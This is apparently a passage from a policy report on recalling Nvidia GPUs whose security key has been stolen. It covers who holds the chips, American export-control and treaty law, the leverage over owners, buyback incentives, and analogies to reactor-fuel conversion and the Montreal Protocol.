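**US companies' own sites** may be the largest group. Hyperscalers would own about 280,000 of the 500,000 GPUs in the base case if their share matched their 56% share of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* puts 55% of the world's hyperscale capacity in the United States. If the American hyperscalers kept 45% of their Blackwell Ultra chips abroad, they would have 126,000 there. The true number is probably lower, because Synergy also counts foreign companies and ordinary cloud computing.

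**Foreign clouds and state-backed projects** overlap heavily. Projects backed by foreign governments, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", accounted for about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, or 75,000 GPUs in the base case. Companies own most of these projects, and Epoch AI reports that the customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Including other foreign clouds could bring the total to 125,000 GPUs. The total can hardly be higher, because owners outside the hyperscalers, xAI, CoreWeave and China hold only about a quarter of Nvidia's computing power, and some of them are American.

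A separate dataset offers a check on these two estimates. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public reports on 775 existing and planned data-center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 56% of the AI projects by investment value. If US companies hold the full 126,000, the estimates above imply a share of 50 to 63%. The check is weak because the dataset stops in 2024 and a quarter of the AI investment had no identified operator.

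**Chinese buyers of licensed chips** hold none of the chips in the base case, because the United States has not allowed Blackwell Ultra sales to China. Their compliance would matter if the stolen key covered older chips. Epoch AI estimates that they held about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips by the end of 2025. Over half of them were H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia designed to comply with export rules.

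**Holders of smuggled chips** are missing from Epoch AI's headline ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes one estimate of smuggled chips from indictments and press investigations, and another from the number and size of Chinese resellers. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If smugglers obtained the same share of Blackwell Ultra as of Nvidia's other chips, they would have about 27,500 of the chips in the base case.

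| Holder | Base case, GPUs | Everything Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| US companies' own sites abroad | Up to 126,000 | Up to 3.2 million |
| Foreign clouds and state-backed projects | 75,000–125,000 | 1.8–3 million |
| Chinese buyers of licensed chips | None | 0.4 million |
| Holders of smuggled chips | 12,000–67,000 | 0.3–1.6 million |

The rows can't simply be added up, because most smuggled chips seem to have passed through server makers or small Asian cloud companies, and sales records may still list them there. For example, the Singaporean company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is unproven where the rest went, but a recall notice sent to the address on the invoice might not reach whoever has them now.

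### What American law can require after a sale

American export controls still apply to a chip after it is sold. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, tightened them with a rule that requires data centers anywhere in the world to get a licence before giving companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s.

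The rule can apply to chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center needs a new authorization if it later starts serving restricted customers. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chip, even if the chip never moves. The requirement applies even to operators that had no part in importing the hardware, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators already serving restricted customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

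A general order to surrender chips would probably need a new law, since it would go further than the present rule. An owner who keeps the same chip in the same building, for the same customers, has neither transferred it nor changed its use. WilmerHale doubts that Congress gave BIS authority even for everything in the present rule, because BIS had supported a bill to grant it such powers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia also wants Congress to provide explicit authority.

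For smuggled chips, however, American export regulations already forbid anyone to use, store or service an item they know was exported illegally. A holder who knows a chip was smuggled therefore has no legal right under those regulations to keep running it, whether or not its key was compromised.

BIS could make surrender of the affected chips a condition of the export licences it issues. It could do this under the November rule, which requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule exempts American-owned recipients if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report on each shipment. Those reports would be a useful start to a register because they name the parties, the destination, the product and the quantity. However, the published list of their contents does not include serial numbers.

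Sales to Britain, France or Canada generally need no licence, so the duty would have to be in the sales contract. Nvidia could require every buyer to register its chips, admit inspectors, report resales and surrender, at a price set by an agreed formula, any chip whose root key is stolen. Server makers would have to pass the same terms on to their customers. The November rule already requires suppliers to warn buyers about later changes of use when no licence is needed, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so suppliers could communicate these terms in the same way.

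A clause in a sales contract would be easier to enforce abroad than a government order, because courts in more than 170 countries will normally enforce an arbitration award between two companies, while few would carry out an American regulator's command. Leasing also helps, because a finance company can ask a local court to order the return of its property. But neither method works on chips that Nvidia has already sold outright without such a clause.

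### Why an order cannot seize a chip

International law lets a country regulate its own companies' conduct abroad but bars it from sending officials to enforce those rules in another country without that country's consent. Richardson and colleagues point out that control of a data center depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments, as well as a legal claim.

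An American hyperscaler would usually cooperate because its headquarters can direct its foreign subsidiaries and has much to lose at home. The host government could still object. In 1982 President Reagan forbade American companies' foreign subsidiaries and licensees to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, even under contracts they had already signed. France ordered the local subsidiary of the Texas company Dresser to deliver its compressors anyway. The subsidiary complied, and the US government punished it by cutting off its American supplies. A Dutch court also ordered an American-owned company to honour its contract. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

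A host government might refuse to let a hyperscaler remove chips that serve its hospitals or tax office until replacements are running. Replacing chips in batches would avoid much of that conflict.

American courts can order the forfeiture of smuggled goods held abroad, but authorities there still have to seize them. Police in Malaysia or Singapore might do so. In mainland China, it isn't even illegal to resell chips that the United States has banned from export, according to Epoch AI.

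### Claims under investment treaties

A government that helps with the recall could face claims from the owners. Investment treaties let foreign investors take a host government to international arbitration if it expropriates their property without compensation. A Singaporean company with chips in Malaysia might have a claim against Malaysia. A French company could not normally use such a treaty against France, and would have to rely on French and European law. Neither could easily claim against the United States, because the treaties protect investments located in the country facing the claim, and these chips are elsewhere.

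Arbitrators, like American judges, distinguish between taking property and regulating it. In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), a tribunal held that Costa Rica owed full compensation for land it had taken for a nature reserve, however good the purpose. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), another tribunal rejected a Canadian company's claim over California's ban on a fuel additive, because the ban served a public purpose and did not discriminate. Physically collecting chips looks more like the taking of land in *Santa Elena*.

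Some treaties make an exception for essential security. India relied on such an exception after it cancelled a satellite company's right to use certain frequencies, partly for military needs. In 2016 the tribunal in *CC/Devas v. India* found that security justified reserving 60% of the frequencies, and held India liable for the rest. A host government would find it harder to rely on the exception if the threat was mainly to American security.

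If foreign investors protected by treaties owned all 75,000–125,000 GPUs at foreign clouds and state-backed projects, their claims could reach $2.2–3.6 billion at the depreciated value of $29,000 per GPU. The actual total would be smaller because many owners are local, but a host government would have little reason to risk even part of this sum for an American recall unless the US government promised to cover it. Paying each owner fairly when the GPUs are collected would remove most of the claim.

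### How long an owner could hold out

Washington and Nvidia could withhold several things from an owner who refuses.

**New chips** matter most to companies that want to grow. An owner that couldn't buy them could keep running its old chips for their remaining five years or more, but it would lose about $32,000 of output a year for each new GPU it went without, valued at the six-year rental rate. A cloud provider that had planned to double its fleet would lose more in one year than its old chips are worth. It would find few substitutes, because AMD and Google are also American, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

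However, refusing sales would also hurt Nvidia. State-backed projects bring it about $16 billion a quarter if their share is still 15%, more than the $14 billion owners would lose in the whole base case. Nvidia could plausibly cut off one uncooperative cloud company, but not Britain, France and Canada together.

Washington has already used most of this threat against Chinese companies. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, and Eastland reports that another bill headed for the defense package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block Blackwell-class chips from China for at least 18 months. Washington still has some influence because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

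Owners can more easily do without firmware updates and technical support, because a GPU keeps working after its support contract ends. If the governance mechanism requires regular licences, refusing to renew them would normally be the strongest form of pressure, but an owner with access to the stolen key can forge them. An owner running its own models could probably use old software for years, despite its unfixed security flaws. A cloud provider that sells Confidential Computing would lose customers much sooner.

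An owner cut off from spare parts would lose GPUs slowly. At the 0.82% annual failure rate recorded for H100s at the Delta cluster, an owner who could replace nothing would lose about 4% of its GPUs in five years. Meta reported a much higher rate of problems while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, with 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory in 54 days. Even if every interruption had destroyed a GPU, which is unlikely, more than 60% of the chips would survive five years at that rate. Owners can also take parts from dead machines, and Reuters reported in 2025 that China has an unofficial repair trade for banned Nvidia chips. Large racks are more vulnerable because the failure of a switch that only Nvidia makes can affect many GPUs.

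**Cloud contracts** can put pressure on owners abroad within months. Congress could forbid American companies to rent compromised chips after a certain date. The neocloud that borrowed to buy 10,000 GPUs has $272 million a year available for loan payments when it rents them out at $4 an hour each. If it lost half its customers, it would have about $97 million to cover $99 million in payments. The ban would barely affect a state-backed project that serves its own ministries.

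American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $70,000 for a $35,000 GPU, and prison for deliberate violations. A company with no American assets or business could ignore the fine indefinitely, but BIS could put it on the Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending it controlled American products without a licence.

Washington can also press the host government. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, and that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Local disclosure rules could help a recall more than a larger American fine would, because inspectors would know where to look.

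### Which owners would surrender

Under the decision rule for buybacks, the lowest payment that makes surrender worthwhile is

*B* = (1 − *q*)*V* − *qF* − *T*

As before, *V* is the chip's value to its holder, *q* the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *T* the value of priority delivery.

For American and allied owners, *V* is the $37,000 estimated for a one-year-old Blackwell Ultra GPU. *V* is far higher in China. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, or over $110,000 per GPU. They wanted more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, or about $375,000 per GPU if it also holds eight. Both prices come from one unnamed person and may exceed what buyers paid.

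| Holder | *V* | *T* | *q* | *F* | Lowest sufficient payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company's site abroad | $37,000 | $8,000 | 90% | $70,000 | Nothing |
| Foreign cloud, host government helps | $37,000 | $8,000 | 50% | $32,000 | Nothing |
| Foreign cloud, host government does not help | $37,000 | $8,000 | 10% | $32,000 | $22,000 |
| Chinese buyer of a licensed H200 | $112,500 | None | 5% | None | $107,000 |
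| Holder of a smuggled Blackwell GPU in China | $375,000 | None | 5% | None | $356,000 |

The values of *q* are guesses, and nobody has run a recall that could test them. The $32,000 penalty is the cost of going without one new GPU for a year. The table therefore shows how strong each owner's incentives would be, but does not predict what share of owners would comply.

**US companies** have every reason to surrender chips at their own sites, and the host government is the main obstacle.

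Foreign clouds would probably comply if they received the full $29,000 and an early place in the queue, even with no risk of detection, because together these equal the chip's value to them. Payment is therefore more useful here than anywhere else. The calculation leaves out the politics of state-backed projects. A government that built a data center to depend less on foreigners may not want to hand its chips to an American inspector at any ordinary price.

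**Chinese companies** might be more willing than the table suggests. CNA reports that several large internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If three of them refused to surrender a total of 30,000 for $27,000 per card, roughly the original price, they would gain about $2.6 billion at the grey-market value. Losing the $35 billion card order might cost them more. But Beijing would also influence their decision, and a 2021 Chinese law allows it to punish organizations that help carry out foreign sanctions against Chinese companies.

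Compliance also depends on where the chips are. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that US licences allow each buyer up to 100,000 H200s, but that most must stay outside the mainland. A cooperative host government could inspect those chips but couldn't easily force the Chinese parent company to accept the price.

**Holders of smuggled chips** would almost certainly refuse. They would have to admit to having an illegal chip and would receive less than a tenth of its market price. Even if the regulator could collect a $70,000 penalty, a $29,000 payment would persuade them only if the chance of detection exceeded 78%. Paying the full market price of $356,000 for each of 27,500 GPUs would reward the smugglers and cost $9.8 billion, more than two-thirds of the total compensation in the base case.

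A regulator should therefore expect to lose these chips. They amount to about 69,000 H100-equivalents, or 170,000 at the top of the range. That is comparable to a cluster for training a large model, though smugglers have probably scattered them among many buyers. The licence check was meant for such holders, so even a recall that went very well elsewhere could leave the check broken for the people it was most needed to control.

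### China's dispute with Nvidia over the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was ready. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

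Nvidia denied the allegation and said its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, location checks need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, but they raise the same question of whether foreign customers trust Nvidia.

Despite the denial, Beijing effectively stopped H20 sales in August 2025, weeks after Washington had allowed them again. In January 2026 customs officials told agents that the more powerful H200 could not enter China either, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) describes narrow planned exceptions, such as university research laboratories, and says the military, government agencies, state-owned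 companies and operators of critical infrastructure would remain barred on security grounds.

According to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), Beijing loosened its position in July to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in Chinese AI, while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries followed in August, but by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without approval to enter the mainland. At $27,000 each, they are worth about $16 billion.

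Beijing probably had motives besides security. Keeping Nvidia out helps Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and TradingPedia's sources could not tell whether Beijing wanted to protect them, block the chip or gain an advantage in trade talks. The motive may not matter much for a recall, because the government still holds most of these chips back even though Chinese companies badly want them and grey-market prices have tripled in a year.

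### Why an owner might refuse a free replacement

A replacement chip would restore the technical protection that the theft removed, but it would also restore American control. If the old mechanism could stop an unlicensed chip from computing, the new one could too. A government that worries about kill switches would therefore have a reason to keep the compromised chip.

A state that obtained a copy of the stolen key might prefer to keep its old chips, because it would no longer depend on Nvidia's approval. The thief could still tamper with the state's machines, but the state could reduce that risk by isolating them from outside networks. Owners might also distrust the exchange, since replacement hardware from a foreign government's recall is an obvious opportunity for espionage.

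American promises would help only if buyers believed them. The tracking bill does not require kill switches, but a foreign government's lawyers would notice that it does not forbid them either. *The Chip Security Act*, a page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, claims that it does. A later licensing law could also require kill switches.

Owners abroad might accept the replacement chips if control were shared. The new chips could be designed to accept only firmware signed by both the chipmaker and an agency in the owner's country. Neither could then change the mechanism alone, and a thief would need to steal keys from both organizations. But the foreign agency could also block an update that tightened the rules or fixed an urgent flaw. Allied governments might agree to this arrangement, but the United States would be very unlikely to offer it to China.

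### Research reactors

The United States has persuaded many foreign operators of working research reactors to give up highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a nuclear weapon. In 1978 the US Department of Energy began developing low-enriched fuel that would let the reactors do the same work. Later programs helped operators with safety studies, paid for some of the new fuel, and took back old American and Russian fuel. Wealthier countries generally paid to return their own fuel.

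The United States backed its offers with the threat of withholding fuel. A 1992 law allowed exports of highly enriched fuel only if no suitable substitute existed and the operator agreed to convert once one became available. In more than four decades, over 100 reactors and medical-isotope plants have converted or shut down, and the United States has helped remove or dispose of several tonnes of weapons-usable material.

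Germany and South Africa were exceptions. Germany opened a reactor near Munich in 2004 that used highly enriched uranium despite American objections, and obtained the fuel from Russia instead. South Africa converted its Safari-1 reactor but declined American requests to give up its remaining weapons-grade uranium, which it saw as a national asset.

The program to convert research reactors to new fuel is good evidence that foreign operators will accept a paid replacement that does the same work, but it took far longer than an accelerator lasts. Reactors also need fresh fuel, so an operator that loses its supplier must eventually stop, whereas an accelerator needs only electricity. The few hundred research reactors are at known sites, many of them under international inspection, while even one neocloud may own thousands of GPUs. The new fuel also gave Washington no way to switch a reactor off.

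### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and foam. Poorer countries had caused little of the damage and objected to paying for the change. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, financed by richer countries, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of switching. The fund covers the extra expense caused by the treaty, such as converting a refrigerator factory, but not the cost of making the factory better than it was.

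The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has approved more than $4 billion since 1991. It granted China $150 million to close its CFC production in stages, with payments that depended on verified reductions. The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the main ozone-depleting substances.

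A chip recall could use the rule on incremental costs, which would cover lost years of service but not an upgrade. It could also be managed like the fund, whose executive committee has equal numbers of seats for richer and poorer countries, so recipients help decide what counts as a fair cost. Foreign governments would trust a similar committee more than a price list from the Commerce Department.

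Hidden accelerators would be harder to detect than emissions of banned chemicals. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Air samples can reveal an illegal factory from hundreds of kilometres away, but a hidden rack of accelerators leaves no such trace, and its power use looks like that of any other rack.

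The fund also mostly changed what factories made next. It let owners of old refrigerators keep using them until they wore out, so it had little need to collect working equipment. The substitute chemicals also didn't give any foreign government power over their users.
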